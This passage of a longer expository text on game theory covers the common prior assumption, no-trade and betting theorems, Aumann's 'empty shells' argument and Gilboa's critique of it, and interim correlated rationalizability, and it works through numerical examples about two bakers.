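This connection holds in every finite model. A bet assigns each player a payoff in each state, and the payoffs in a state add up to zero. A bet is agreeable if, in every state, every player expects to gain. The players have a common prior exactly when no agreeable bet exists. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, trace the result to Stephen Morris's 1991 doctoral thesis, published in 1994, and to independent work by Yossi Feinberg, published in 2000. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) notes that Aumann's agreement theorem follows from this result. If two people openly gave different probabilities to an event, they could bet on it at a price between the two probabilities.

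The argument against speculative trade showed that a common prior rules out agreeable bets. Dov Samet gave a short geometric proof of the converse in 1998. The possible priors that fit a player's present beliefs are the weighted averages of her types' beliefs. These averages form a convex set, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members. A common prior is a distribution that belongs to every player's set. If two such sets do not meet, a flat surface separates them, and its coefficients give the payoffs of a bet. In Gul's example, the ticket is worth 0.11 under every possible prior for player 1 and 0.12 under every possible prior for player 2.

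This gives the CPA a meaning that does not depend on the players' past. Hellman and Pintér write that "posteriors are prior to priors", and they use a model of five states to show that judging by the players' original priors can even give the wrong answer about whether the CPA holds. Player 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}, and player 2 learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. Suppose player 1 began by giving 1/6 to each of the first three states and 1/4 to each of the other two, while player 2 gave 1/5 to each state. Once player 1 learns which set the state is in, she thinks the states in that set are equally likely, as she would if she had started with player 2's prior. The two therefore satisfy the CPA and have no agreeable bet, although they began with different priors.

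The exact equivalence depends on what a modeller requires of the prior. Some models have separate parts, and the players always have common knowledge of which part they are in. A common prior may put all its weight on one part while the players in another part have a bet they all like. A modeller can rule this out by requiring the prior to give every part positive probability. Morris made the stronger requirement that every type of every player have positive probability. Such a prior exists exactly when there is no acceptable bet. A bet is acceptable if no player expects to lose in any state and at least one player expects to gain in some state.

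### Expectations about expectations

The bakers, unlike Gul's players, have a common prior, which gives probability 0.6 to Ann having low costs. Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, described a way to find it in their present beliefs. Start with Bob's probability that Ann's costs are low, which depends on his own costs. Then take Ann's expectation of that probability, Bob's expectation of Ann's expectation, and so on:

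| | If this baker's costs are low | If they are high |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's probability that Ann's costs are low | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Ann's expectation of the line above | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Bob's expectation of the line above | 0.633 | 0.567 |
| Ann's expectation of the line above | 0.611 | 0.583 |

Both columns approach 0.6. Samet proved that in a finite model without separate parts, any such sequence converges to a single number as long as every player gets infinitely many turns. The players have a common prior if and only if, for every quantity, the limit doesn't depend on the order of the turns. The limit is then the quantity's expected value under the common prior.

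His proof treats each player's beliefs as a rule for moving at random between states. In Gul's example, player 1's rule at w is to stay there or move to x, with probability 1/2 each. A distribution is a possible prior for a player if her rule leaves it unchanged, so a common prior is a distribution that every player's rule leaves unchanged. As the players' rules apply in turn, the effect of the starting state fades, so the expectations converge. If every order of the rules leads to the same long-run distribution, each player's rule must leave that distribution unchanged.

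In Gul's example, the ticket fails the test. Player 1 expects 0.11 in every state, so player 2's expectation of her expectation is also 0.11, and the sequence stays at 0.11. If the sequence starts with player 2's expectation, it stays at 0.12.

*Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (2020), which builds on Samet's method, points out that these limits depend only on the players' interim beliefs. So even in the town without a draw, the bakers' 0.6 is a fact about their current beliefs.

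### Agreement about everything that is open

Defining the CPA through bets adds offers to the situation that nobody has made, so Bonanno and Nehring looked for a description in terms of beliefs alone. If everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, a common prior means that the beliefs are identical. When some beliefs are private, Bonanno and Nehring require equality only in the aspects of belief that are common knowledge. An aspect may be the probability of an event, the expected value of a quantity, or the set of actions that a person with given payoffs would think best.

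They had to restrict what counts as an aspect. Suppose Bob has seen how a coin landed and Ann has not. It is common knowledge that he is certain and she is not, but this is a difference in information, not a disagreement. The restriction excludes such cases by requiring that if two distributions agree in some aspect, every mixture of the two also agrees with them in it. "How certain the person is" fails this condition, because a person sure of heads and a person sure of tails are equally certain, but an equal mixture of their distributions leaves a person completely unsure.

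Two people are in comprehensive agreement if there is no permitted aspect in which they commonly believe that they differ. Bonanno and Nehring proved that this is equivalent to a weak form of common prior, one that may give probability zero to the actual state. In one of their examples, player 1 wrongly believes that Harsanyi's name is spelled "Harsaniy" and that everyone agrees about this. Player 2 knows the right spelling and knows about player 1's mistake. A prior that is certain of the wrong spelling meets the weak definition even though the players disagree, because everybody agrees in the state that player 1 imagines.

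Aumann's theorem about correlated equilibrium carries over only if the prior also gives positive probability to the actual state. For two people, this stronger form of the CPA holds exactly when they are in comprehensive agreement, neither is certain of anything false, and they commonly believe that neither is. The added conditions are hard to defend for someone who sees the CPA as a requirement of rationality, because a rational person can be certain of something false.

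With three people, every pair can have a common prior although the whole group does not. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol look at a ball in poor light. Ann cannot tell red from green and thinks them equally likely. Bob cannot tell green from blue and thinks them equally likely. Carol cannot tell red from blue and thinks blue twice as likely as red. Each would recognise the remaining colour. Equal probabilities for the three colours would fit Ann and Bob. Probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 for red, green and blue would fit Bob and Carol, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would fit Ann and Carol. Nothing fits all three people, and they can all expect to gain from this bet:

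| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 14 | −13 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 12 | −11 |
| Carol | −15 | 1 | 10 |

Ann expects 0.5 if the ball looks red or green to her, and she gets 1 if it is blue. The same holds for Bob with his colours, and Carol expects 5/3 or gets 1. All three therefore expect to gain from the bet, yet no two of them openly disagree about anything. Bonanno and Nehring show that their theorems still hold for larger groups if the absence of such bets replaces comprehensive agreement. But each person in the bet has a different stake, so the condition no longer means that people hold equal beliefs about one thing. Bonanno and Nehring doubt that anyone can explain it without implicitly relying on an ex ante stage. Whether such a bet exists still depends only on present beliefs, so the CPA keeps a meaning for larger groups, although it is no longer simply a form of agreement.

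### No finite list of questions is enough

All these tests depend on common knowledge, which involves infinitely many levels of belief. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, found that the CPA implies very little for any finite number of levels.

In his example, an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks it is worth 1 with probability 2/3, so she expects 4/3. A buyer gives that value probability 1/3 and expects 5/3. These beliefs are common knowledge, so the two have no common prior, and both would like to trade at 3/2. Lipman reproduced their first levels of belief in a model that does have a common prior. A small version has eight equally likely states. The asset is worth 1 in L1 to L4 and 2 in H1 to H4, and the players have these partitions:

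| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | L1, L2, H1 | L3, L4, H2 | H3, H4 |
| Buyer | L1, H1, H2 | L2, H3, H4 | L3, L4 |

Suppose the true state is L1. The owner gives probability 2/3 to the asset being worth 1, and the buyer gives it 1/3, as before. In every state the owner considers possible, the buyer's probability is 1/3, so she is certain of it. He is likewise certain that hers is 2/3. The beliefs first differ from the earlier ones at the third level, because the owner thinks the state may be L2, in which the buyer would think it may be H3, and in H3 the owner would know that the asset is worth 2. With 2ᴺ copies of each value instead of four, the beliefs match through level N.

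Lipman proved that this works for every finite model with a shared support. Roughly, this means that no player considers a state possible if another player, in that state, would give it probability zero. The condition fails if, for example, one person is certain that the asset is worth 1 and that the other has ruled this out. When the condition holds, nobody could discover that two people lack a common prior by asking them about any fixed number of levels of belief. An economist who assumes a particular small model can still find out, because she has assumed that the players' possible beliefs are common knowledge.

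It follows that every point in the universal type space is arbitrarily close, in Mertens and Zamir's sense, to one that satisfies the CPA. Lipman warns against concluding that differing priors are unimportant, because closeness of this kind does not guarantee similar behaviour. He also connects two familiar ways the no-trade theorem can fail. The owner and buyer may trade because their priors differ, or because they share a prior but their gains from trade are not quite common knowledge. The first several levels of their beliefs can be the same in both cases.

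### When common priors are rare

Small changes in the bakers' beliefs can destroy their common prior, even though points that satisfy the CPA are close to everything. These results are compatible because Lipman adds new states and new information, while *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012) keeps the players' partitions fixed and varies only their beliefs.

Whether a common prior is rare depends on whether the players' uncertainty forms loops. In Gul's example, a loop runs from w to x to z to y and back to w, because player 1 cannot tell w from x or z from y, and player 2 cannot tell x from z or y from w. At each step, the beliefs of the player who cannot tell the two states apart fix how likely the next state is relative to the last. A common prior requires these ratios to multiply to one, but here they give 1 × 1 × 1 × 2/3. If player 2 could tell x from z, the loop would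 be broken, and the probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 for w, x, y and z would fit everyone's remaining beliefs.

Hellman and Samet call partitions tight if any further information for any player would also add to what is common knowledge. Without loops, every set of beliefs has a common prior. With them, the sets of beliefs that have one are nowhere dense, which means that close to any set of beliefs there is a whole region where none has a common prior. In a finite model without separate parts, one can test for tightness by counting the cells in all the players' partitions. With n players, the total is at most

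(n − 1) × (number of states) + 1,

and it reaches this maximum exactly when the partitions are tight. Two players and four states would need five cells. Gul's example and the bakers' table have only four. More generally, Harsanyi's models treat every combination of types as a state, so they contain loops whenever two or more players have more than one type.

If a public draw produced the players' information, this rarity is not evidence against the CPA, because the draw explains why their beliefs are consistent with one another.

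### Infinite models

The equivalence between common priors and the absence of bets can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the states are the integers. Player 1 cannot tell any odd number from the even number after it, and player 2 cannot tell any even number from the odd number after it. Each player thinks the two numbers they cannot tell apart are equally likely. A common prior would have to give every number the same probability, which is impossible because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one.

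The players do have a bet in which player 1 wins at even numbers and player 2 at odd ones, with stakes that rise from each number to the next but never reach $2. In each pair of states that a player cannot tell apart, she wins the larger stake in one and loses the smaller in the other, so she expects to gain. But the expected gains shrink towards zero along the row. If both players insist on an expected gain of at least one cent, the stakes must grow without limit. So if the stakes are bounded and the players require a minimum gain, they have no bet even though they lack a common prior.

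Feinberg proved the equivalence for compact infinite models and gave a countable example where it fails. In *Charges and Bets*, Hellman and Pintér restored it for all infinite models by allowing a broader kind of prior, called a probability charge. Under a charge, the probabilities of finitely many separate events still add up, but those of infinitely many need not. A charge can therefore give each whole number probability zero and the set of all whole numbers probability one. It would be strange to suppose that people ever started from such a prior, and Hellman and Pintér stress that the result does not require an ex ante stage.

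More surprisingly, a model can have a common prior as a whole even though no event that its players could know in common has a common prior of its own. Simon (2000), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Belief Spaces*, constructed such a model for four people. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, explain the paradox with a two-player model whose states are the points on four line segments in a plane. Player 1 learns the horizontal coordinate and player 2 the vertical one, which leaves each of them with two points that seem equally likely. Picking one of the segments at random, and then a point on it uniformly, gives a prior that fits all their beliefs.

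One segment is shifted by an irrational number. If we start at any point, move to the other point that player 1 cannot rule out, then to the other point that player 2 cannot rule out, and keep alternating, we never return to the start. The points we visit form an endless chain, like the whole numbers. At the interim stage, the players have common knowledge that the state is on this chain. The chain has no common prior, and there is a bet on it that both players like. There is no such bet over the whole model, because combining the bets on different chains would require choosing a starting point on each chain, and there is no measurable way to do that. The players therefore could not agree on a bet ex ante but could agree on one once they had their information.

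Hellman and Levy proved that these conflicts disappear when the players' common knowledge is separable, which roughly means that the answers to a countable list of yes-or-no questions settle everything that is common knowledge. Finite models always meet this condition. Lipman's result is also slightly weaker in infinite models. Lipman (2010), in *Finite order implications of common priors in infinite models*, found that with countably many states, the CPA places one more restriction on finite levels of belief, requiring the probabilities that the players' priors give to remote states to shrink at the same rate.

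The newest result, in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (revised in February 2026), extends Morris's theorem about acceptable bets to infinite models, with or without charges. The paper gives two examples that have the same common priors, but the players have an acceptable bet in only one of them. So in general, neither a single distribution nor a set of them can represent the consistency of beliefs. Consistency depends on how the players' sets of possible priors are positioned relative to each other, and the paper recommends the term "consistency of beliefs" in place of "common prior". In a finite model such as the bakers', a distribution is still enough, because an acceptable bet is impossible exactly when some common prior gives every type a positive probability.

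## Whether a player can hold a prior over her own type

Ann's beliefs about Bob do not determine the prior probability that her own costs are low. Someone who takes the ex ante stage literally must therefore say when, or from what standpoint, Ann could have been unsure of her own type. If her type is her cost level, she could have been unsure of it before she checked her accounts. But the question is harder if her type includes her temperament, her upbringing and everything else that shapes her beliefs, because it is unclear who would hold the prior.

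### Empty shells

Aumann proposed an answer in the 1985 working paper that became his article on correlated equilibrium. In Gilboa's reconstruction, Aumann began from the fact that people hold different beliefs partly because they have had different experiences. He therefore supposed that each person started life with a prior and updated it on everything that happened to her. Gilboa grants that this is unrealistic, but Savage similarly reduced all the decisions of a lifetime to one "grand decision". People also differ at birth, since their genes may affect both their tastes and their priors. Aumann therefore treated genes as one more piece of information and imagined each person before she received it.

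This leaves an empty shell, a reasoner that can do logic and mathematics but does not know which person it will become. The shell then learns its genes, updates, and becomes a person with tastes and beliefs. Aumann wrote that "there cannot be any reason to distinguish between the empty shells" and concluded that they must have the same prior, which is the common prior assumption.

The step about genes has its own difficulty. Suppose the shells give a new bakery a 0.4 chance of surviving its first year, and that a hopeful temperament has no connection with survival. A shell that learns it will be hopeful has learned nothing about bakeries, so its probability stays at 0.4. If Ann puts the chance at 0.7 because she is hopeful by nature, she did not reach that number by updating on her genes, but because her genes gave her a different prior. The story of the shells therefore does not explain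 Ann's actual belief, though it may show what she ought to believe.

Hanson makes a similar demand in his argument about the origins of priors, but without imagining a reasoner who existed before Ann. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes his requirement as treating the details of one's creation like an update. Ann can meet this requirement and keep her 0.7 only if she thinks she would have been less hopeful in circumstances where bakeries were less likely to survive.

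Gilboa also doubts the inference from "no reason to distinguish" to "the same prior". If a state describes everything relevant, one can prove that players have common knowledge of their priors, but there is no similar proof that the priors are equal. Aumann looked for the causes of people's differences and imagined a time before those causes. One could just as well look for the causes of their agreement, such as a shared schooling, and imagine a time when they still differed. Gilboa remarks that scientists often find agreement more puzzling than difference.

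Aumann's wider aim was a framework with no content of its own, in which only information would rule anything out. In such a framework, both different priors and equal priors would be unexplained assumptions. Even for a single shell, it is unclear which prior would count as having no content. The principle of indifference does not settle this, because the prior it gives depends on how the shell describes the possibilities.

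Shells might also be unable to have probabilities. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all derived a person's probabilities from her preferences. If shells are pure reasoners that do not care about anything, they have no preferences from which to derive a prior. Aumann suggested to Gilboa in 1992 that shells might instead have preferences like anyone else's. An outcome for a shell would specify which player it becomes, which game that player is in and how the game ends, and the shell would value the outcome as that player does. Gilboa finds this consistent but still odd, because shells exist only before there is anything to choose. They also cannot speak, so they could not even answer hypothetical questions about their preferences.

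Suppose a shell is indifferent between $10 for Ann and $10 for Bob. It may think it is equally likely to become either and that both value the money equally. Or it may think it is twice as likely to become Ann and that the money is worth twice as much to Bob. We cannot tell which from its choices between such prizes unless we already know how to put Ann's and Bob's payoffs on one scale.

### The flaw Aumann found

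Aumann dropped the argument for a different reason, which he explained to Gilboa in 1986. Suppose two shells, a and b, hold the same list of beliefs, word for word, and the list includes "I am smarter". Then each is certain that it is smarter than the other. Good reasoners might not believe this without evidence, but Gilboa thinks logic alone would not stop each shell from believing "I am more likely to become player 1".

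Suppose that one of two shells, a and b, will become Ann and the other Bob, and that each gives probability 0.7 to "I will become Ann". Shell a then gives probability 0.7 to a becoming Ann, while b gives it 0.3. The shells have the same beliefs when stated in the first person, but different priors over the same states. Their priors agree only if each gives "I will become Ann" probability 1/2, so the argument needs the further assumption that each shell considers both equally likely to become Ann.

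Gilboa argues that banning the word "I" and writing every belief in terms of a and b would not repair the argument. Identical lists of beliefs would then mean identical priors, but one shell would still need the belief "I am a" and the other "I am b", so their lists would differ and the shells would no longer be identical. Without these beliefs, a shell would not know whose payoff to maximise, even after it had become a player. Still emptier shells might not yet know which of them is a and which is b, but something would then have to inform them.

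Gilboa pictures an angel who whispers "You are Yisrael" in one shell's ear and "You are David" in the other's. A shell can use the message only if it knows that the ear is its own, but then it could already tell itself apart from the other shell. If both shells instead hear the same radio broadcast, they remain alike, because they started out alike and process the same words in the same way. An announcement that the shell by the window is David does not help a shell that has no way to think "I am the one by the window". Gilboa concludes that a rational being that does not already know its own identity can never learn it from anyone else. Infants do learn who they are, but in his view they cannot be fully rational when they do.

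Gilboa's conclusion is convincing for a reasoner without first-person thoughts, but less convincing for one that has them. Two patients with total amnesia could wake in identical hospital rooms, each wearing a wristband with her name on it. Before they look, both think "this is my wrist", and all their other thoughts match too. Each can still learn her name by reading her wristband. Gilboa could answer that "my wrist" already refers to a different wrist for each patient, but "I" also referred to a different shell for each of Aumann's two shells when both believed "I am smarter".

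Aumann's argument therefore fails whether or not the shells can think "I". If they can, someone can tell them who they are, but having the same thoughts does not give them the same prior. If they cannot, it does, but no message could turn them into Ann and Bob.

This does not affect ordinary ignorance about one's own type. In the town where the flour merchant held a draw, Ann did not know her costs beforehand, but she knew which bakery was hers, so the merchant could tell her the result.

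### Choosing from behind a veil

In his working paper, Aumann mentioned earlier uses of a similar standpoint in moral and political philosophy. In the 1950s, Harsanyi asked which social arrangements an impartial observer would prefer if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles people would choose in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own place in society. Binmore (2007) writes that people behind the veil would see advantages as distributed "as though by a lottery".

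Only Harsanyi gave the lottery definite odds. Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality* that people in the original position should maximise expected utility. Gaus and Thrasher (2015) recount in *Rational choice and the original position* that Rawls relied for much of his career on the maximin rule, which selects the arrangement with the best worst outcome. Suppose that Ann and Bob earn the same amount and value money equally, and that a new rule would cost Ann 3 thousand and bring Bob 4 thousand. Someone with an equal chance of being either expects to gain 0.5 thousand, so she approves. Someone who follows maximin needs no prior over who she is, and she rejects the new rule because it makes the worst position worse.

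Harsanyi's observer has such a prior, but Harsanyi gave her equal odds to make her impartial, not to estimate anything. The odds would be the same whatever Ann and Bob believed about each other, whereas a common prior has to fit those beliefs. Philosophers also dispute equal odds as a moral assumption. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman argues that the version the philosopher Lara Buchak uses is untenable.

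The observer never has to be told who she is, since a living person can do the exercise by setting her own interests aside. Gilboa still thinks his conclusion weakens most arguments from an original position, because they treat the people behind the veil as both rational and identical. The problem is more serious for the CPA, because the players must come out from behind the veil with exactly the beliefs they now hold. According to Bonanno and Nehring, Binmore and Brandenburger (1990) forcefully criticize veil-of-ignorance interpretations of the CPA as implausibly counterfactual. We can make sense of what Ann would believe if she had not opened her books, but if we ask what she would believe if she were not yet anyone in particular, it is unclear whether the question is still about Ann.

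### What the probability could mean

In the simplest case, a prior over one's own type is a credence, or degree of belief, that one once held. Ann had such a credence before the draw. But a person's earliest beliefs do not always supply such a prior. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* describes a robot that already has evidence in its memory when it first starts up. If Ann had known her costs from the beginning, her earliest credence that they were low would have been 1 or 0. Meacham adds that a being who had always existed would have no earliest credences.

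Some philosophers use a hypothetical prior instead, which Meacham calls an ur-prior. The rule he examines requires that at any time

cr(A) = up(A | E),

where cr(A) is a person's credence in A, up is her ur-prior and E is all the evidence she has at that time. One advantage of the rule concerns forgetting. Suppose someone learns that a fair coin landed heads and later forgets it. Ordinary conditioning would keep her certain of heads forever, but this rule returns her to 1/2.

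An ur-prior can differ from what a person would believe if she lacked some of her evidence. Meacham takes a case from the philosopher Patrick Maher in which an author knows that her work is popular and considers this a sign that it is important. If she had not known that it was popular, she would not have considered popularity a sign of importance. Her beliefs then would be a poor guide to how she now weighs the evidence. Similarly, if Ann had not known her own costs, she might have been a more careless person, with different opinions about Bob too.

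Whether Ann's ur-prior gives her own type a definite probability depends on what an ur-prior is. On one account, it is any function that satisfies the rule at every time in her life. Meacham shows that if a person has always had some piece of evidence, a function can give that evidence any probability above zero and still satisfy the rule. So if Ann has always known that her costs are low, she has no definite ur-prior for that fact. But if she later lost all her evidence to amnesia and had a credence of 0.5 that her costs are low, her ur-prior for it would have to be 0.5.

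Meacham prefers to understand ur-priors as evidential standards, such as a person's views about what one should believe given various bodies of evidence. Ann may think, for example, that someone with no evidence about her costs should give low costs a probability of 0.6. She can think this even if she has always known her costs. But Bob's standards may differ from hers, and Meacham allows that a person's standards can change. A defender of the uniqueness thesis would reply that only one set of standards is rational, a claim already in dispute when Aumann defended the CPA.

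*Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) shows that a shift from a prior to a set of posteriors can be represented as conditioning exactly when the prior and posteriors satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. This principle roughly requires a person's present credences to match what she expects her later credences to be. Every prior we get by varying the probabilities of Ann's types passes this test, whether or not she ever held it, so the result does not settle whether she can hold a prior over her own type.

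The probability can also summarise what other people believe. Let w be the prior probability that Ann's costs are low. Her own beliefs do not determine w. It is 0.6 because Bob's two types give probabilities of 4/5 and 2/5 to her costs being low. If they gave 8/11 and 4/13 instead, w would be 0.5, even though Ann's beliefs about his costs would be the same. The 0.6 therefore depends on Bob's beliefs about Ann, and she need never have been unsure of her costs.

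### When the probability affects a choice

For many decisions, Ann does not need to settle what w means, because its value makes no difference. Let w(t) be the probability of her type t, and let a(t) be the action that her policy prescribes for that type. Hold Bob's policy fixed, and let Uₜ(a) be the payoff that type t expects from action a, given her beliefs about Bob. The ex ante value of Ann's policy is

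Σ w(t) × Uₜ(a(t)),

where the sum runs over her types. Each action appears in only one term. If the policy prescribes an inferior action for a type with positive probability, switching to a better one raises that term and leaves the others alone. The best policy therefore prescribes the best action for each type, and any prior that gives every type positive probability selects the same actions.

In the decision about the second shop, low-cost Ann expects −2 from opening it and high-cost Ann expects 3. The four policies have these values:

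| Policy | Ex ante value | If w = 0.2 | If w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open only if costs are high | 3(1 − w) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Always open | 3 − 5w | 2.0 | 0 |
| Never open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open only if costs are low | −2w | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The policy of opening only if costs are high is best for every w strictly between 0 and 1. The prior affects only how the other policies compare with each other.

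That comparison matters if Ann has to sign or refuse a lease before she looks at her books. She must then choose between always opening and never opening, and always opening is better only if w is below 0.6. In this case, though, she does not know her costs, so she can use her current credence.

The meaning of w matters in practice when Ann knows her type but one type's payoff depends on what her policy prescribes for another. Suppose the town council will pay her 4 thousand if her costs are high, but only if it correctly predicts that she would have contributed 3 thousand had they been low. A policy of contributing is worth 4(1 − w) − 3w = 4 − 7w, and refusing is worth nothing, so contributing is better if w is below 4/7. She cannot maximise the two terms separately, because her action when her costs are low changes her payoff when they are high. If money were worth twice as much to her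 when her costs were high, the threshold would rise to 8/11.

In an ordinary game, Bob's choice depends on what he expects each type of Ann to do. But to test for equilibrium, we hold Bob's policy fixed and check whether Ann would gain by changing hers, so what she prescribes for one type does not affect the payoff of another. The link between types appears only if Bob, like the council, can observe or predict her policy and respond to it.

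If Ann's costs are low, she now has credence 1 that they are, and on that credence she should refuse to contribute. To judge the policy as a whole, she needs a value of w from another source. It could come from the credence she held before a draw, from her evidential standards or from Bob's beliefs. These sources may give different values, and the council's scheme can be worth joining on one value but not on another.

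## Redundant types and interim correlated rationalizability

Two models can give the players exactly the same belief hierarchies and still lead to different predictions, even though Ann's best choice in an ordinary game depends only on her present beliefs. Because of that dependence, someone who knew every level of both players' beliefs might expect to predict their behaviour without any prior.

### One hierarchy, two models

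*Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* (Ely and Pęski, 2006) gives an example with two states, +1 and −1. Ann and Bob each choose A, B or Out. A player who chooses a letter gets 1 if both choose the same letter in state +1 or different letters in state −1, and loses 10 otherwise, including when the other player chooses Out. A player who chooses Out always gets 0.

Suppose it is common knowledge that both players consider the states equally likely. The simplest model gives each player one type. Bob's only type has no information about the state, so his action cannot vary with it. Whatever Ann expects him to do, any letter she chooses fits the state with probability at most 1/2, so her expected payoff from choosing it is at most 1 × 1/2 − 10 × 1/2 = −4.5. Ann therefore chooses Out, and so does Bob.

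Another model gives each player two types, heads and tails. All four combinations are equally likely, and the state is +1 exactly when the types match. Ann's heads type thinks Bob is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she gives each state probability 1/2. Ann's tails type and both of Bob's types do the same. It is again common knowledge that everyone considers the states equally likely, so all these types have the same hierarchy as the types in the one-type model. Each player's two types are therefore redundant.

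Yet the players can now do better. If each chooses A with heads and B with tails, their letters match exactly when the state is +1. Both earn 1 for certain, and neither gains by changing her strategy alone, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose Out. Neither player learns anything about the state from her own type, but the two types together reveal it.

The mediator in the game of chicken only had to correlate the drivers' actions with each other. Here the letters must also be correlated with the state, so a mediator who does not know the state cannot help. In the one-type model, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to choose Out.

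Ely and Pęski relate this to the dispute between Gul and Aumann. Gul thought hierarchies were the better way to describe players, and Aumann replied that hierarchies and models with types were interchangeable. The example shows that they are interchangeable for describing beliefs but not for predicting equilibrium play.

### Forecasts that vary with the state

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, proposed a method of prediction that depends only on the hierarchy. It deletes actions in rounds, as rationalizability does under complete information, but separately for each type. A type's forecast is a probability distribution ν over the other players' types, the state θ and the other players' actions. An action survives a round for type tᵢ of player i if some forecast meets these conditions:

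- ν gives positive probability to an action of another player's type only if that action survived the previous round for that type.
- The action maximises player i's expected payoff under ν.
- ν agrees with what tᵢ believes about the others' types and the state. That is, Σ ν(t₋ᵢ, θ, a₋ᵢ) = πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ), where πᵢ is her belief and the sum runs over the others' actions a₋ᵢ.

The interim correlated rationalizable actions are those that survive every round of elimination. The conditions allow Ann to believe that a single type of Bob will act differently in different states.

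In the one-type model, Ann may forecast that with probability 1/2 the state is +1 and Bob chooses A, and that otherwise the state is −1 and he chooses B. Choosing A then gives her a payoff of 1 for certain, so A survives the first round. B survives because she may forecast the reverse, and Out survives because she may expect Bob to choose Out. The same holds for Bob. Since the first round deletes nothing, the same forecasts remain available and later rounds delete nothing either. All three actions also survive for every type in the two-type model.

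Dekel and colleagues proved that types with the same hierarchy always have the same surviving actions, even if they come from different models. In the first round, the others may do anything, and their actions may vary with the state in any way, so only a type's first-order beliefs, which are her beliefs about the state, matter. In the second round, her beliefs about which of the others' actions have survived also matter. Those actions depend on the others' first-order beliefs, so her second-order beliefs determine which of her own actions survive. Each further round depends on one more level of her beliefs. The surviving actions are also exactly those consistent with common certainty that everyone is rational and has the beliefs in the model.

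Ann can think that Bob's action is correlated with a state he knows nothing about, even if she does not think the state influences him. Aumann had argued that a player can expect two opponents to act alike without suspecting collusion, and Dekel and colleagues treat the state as if it were the action of one more opponent. If Ann does not know what determines which of his reasonable actions Bob will take, she can be rational without treating his choice as independent of the state.

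A compromise would allow correlation among opponents but not between their actions and the state. Dekel and colleagues object that the predictions would depend on bystanders, people whose actions affect nobody. Suppose Ann thinks a bystander knows the state. She could believe that Bob's action goes along with the bystander's and that the bystander's goes along with the state, which brings back the correlation the compromise was meant to exclude.

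Allowing these forecasts has a drawback, which the same paper illustrates with a betting game. Two states are equally likely, and Ann and Bob each decide whether to bet. Betting costs 1, and not betting pays 0. If both bet, Bob also pays Ann 3 in one state, and she pays him 3 in the other. If Ann thinks Bob's decision is independent of the state, she expects to lose 1 by betting, however likely he is to bet. But if she forecasts that he will bet only in the state where she wins, she expects 2 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. Bob may likewise forecast that she will bet only in the state where he wins. Betting is therefore interim correlated rationalizable for both, although they agree about the probabilities of the states and would lose 2 between them whenever both bet. The no-trade theorem does not apply, because they have no common prior about each other's behaviour.

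### Requiring independence

Interim independent rationalizability adds a further condition to the forecasts. Once Ann takes Bob's type as given, she must treat his action as independent of the state. For two players, this means that

ν(t₂, θ, a₂) = π₁(t₂, θ | t₁) × σ(a₂ | t₂),

where σ gives the probability of each action for each type of Bob. The condition rules out betting in the last example. In Ely and Pęski's game, however, it leaves only Out in the one-type model and all three actions in the two-type model. Like Bayesian equilibrium, it can distinguish between types that have the same hierarchy.

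Ely and Pęski also constructed a game with two actions that are played in an equilibrium of the two-type model but fail this test for every type in the universal type space. Each is a best reply only if a player is certain that her opponent will choose one of the two and that his choice varies with the state. She must also consider the states equally likely, be certain that he does, be certain that he is certain that she does, and so on. The universal space contains only one type of each player with this hierarchy of beliefs, so Bob has no second type that could choose a different action.

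Ely and Pęski showed that to predict independent rationalizability in two-player games, one has to know the players' hierarchies and also what each player would believe about the state if she learned the other's type. In the one-type model, Ann would still give each state probability 1/2, while in the two-type model she would become certain of one state. Hierarchies built from these conditional beliefs determine which actions are independently rationalizable in every two-player game, but they do not determine Bayesian equilibrium play.

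Dekel and Siniscalchi do not see how anyone could elicit such beliefs. These beliefs concern what Ann would think after learning Bob's type, and the types she could learn depend on which model the analyst picked. Ely and Pęski suggest asking a player, without mentioning types, which distributions over states and actions she could face, given a set of actions for her opponent.

### When the extra correlation is real

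Which of the two models is right depends on whether a draw took place. Suppose an official tosses two coins, shows one to Ann and the other to Bob, and sets the state according to whether the coins match. The players' types then correspond to real events, and the ex ante stage was real. Ann and Bob could have met before the tosses and agreed to choose A on heads and B on tails. The one-type model would leave out this means of coordination.

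Now suppose there were no coins, and an analyst introduced types only to express that both players consider the states equally likely. "Heads Ann" and "tails Ann" are then two names for the same person with the same beliefs. She cannot tell which she is, so she cannot choose A as one and B as the other, and the correlation between her actions and the state is an artefact of the model.

Dekel and Siniscalchi therefore think that if types only represent beliefs, a theory should treat redundant types alike. If the players have seen coins, Dekel and Siniscalchi would add the coins to the facts the players have beliefs about. Heads Ann then knows that her coin landed heads and tails Ann knows that hers did not, so their hierarchies differ and they are no longer redundant. Dekel and Siniscalchi recommend independent rationalizability only when a model has no redundant types and omits no source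 of correlation. They consider the correlated version more robust when the analyst may have left something out.

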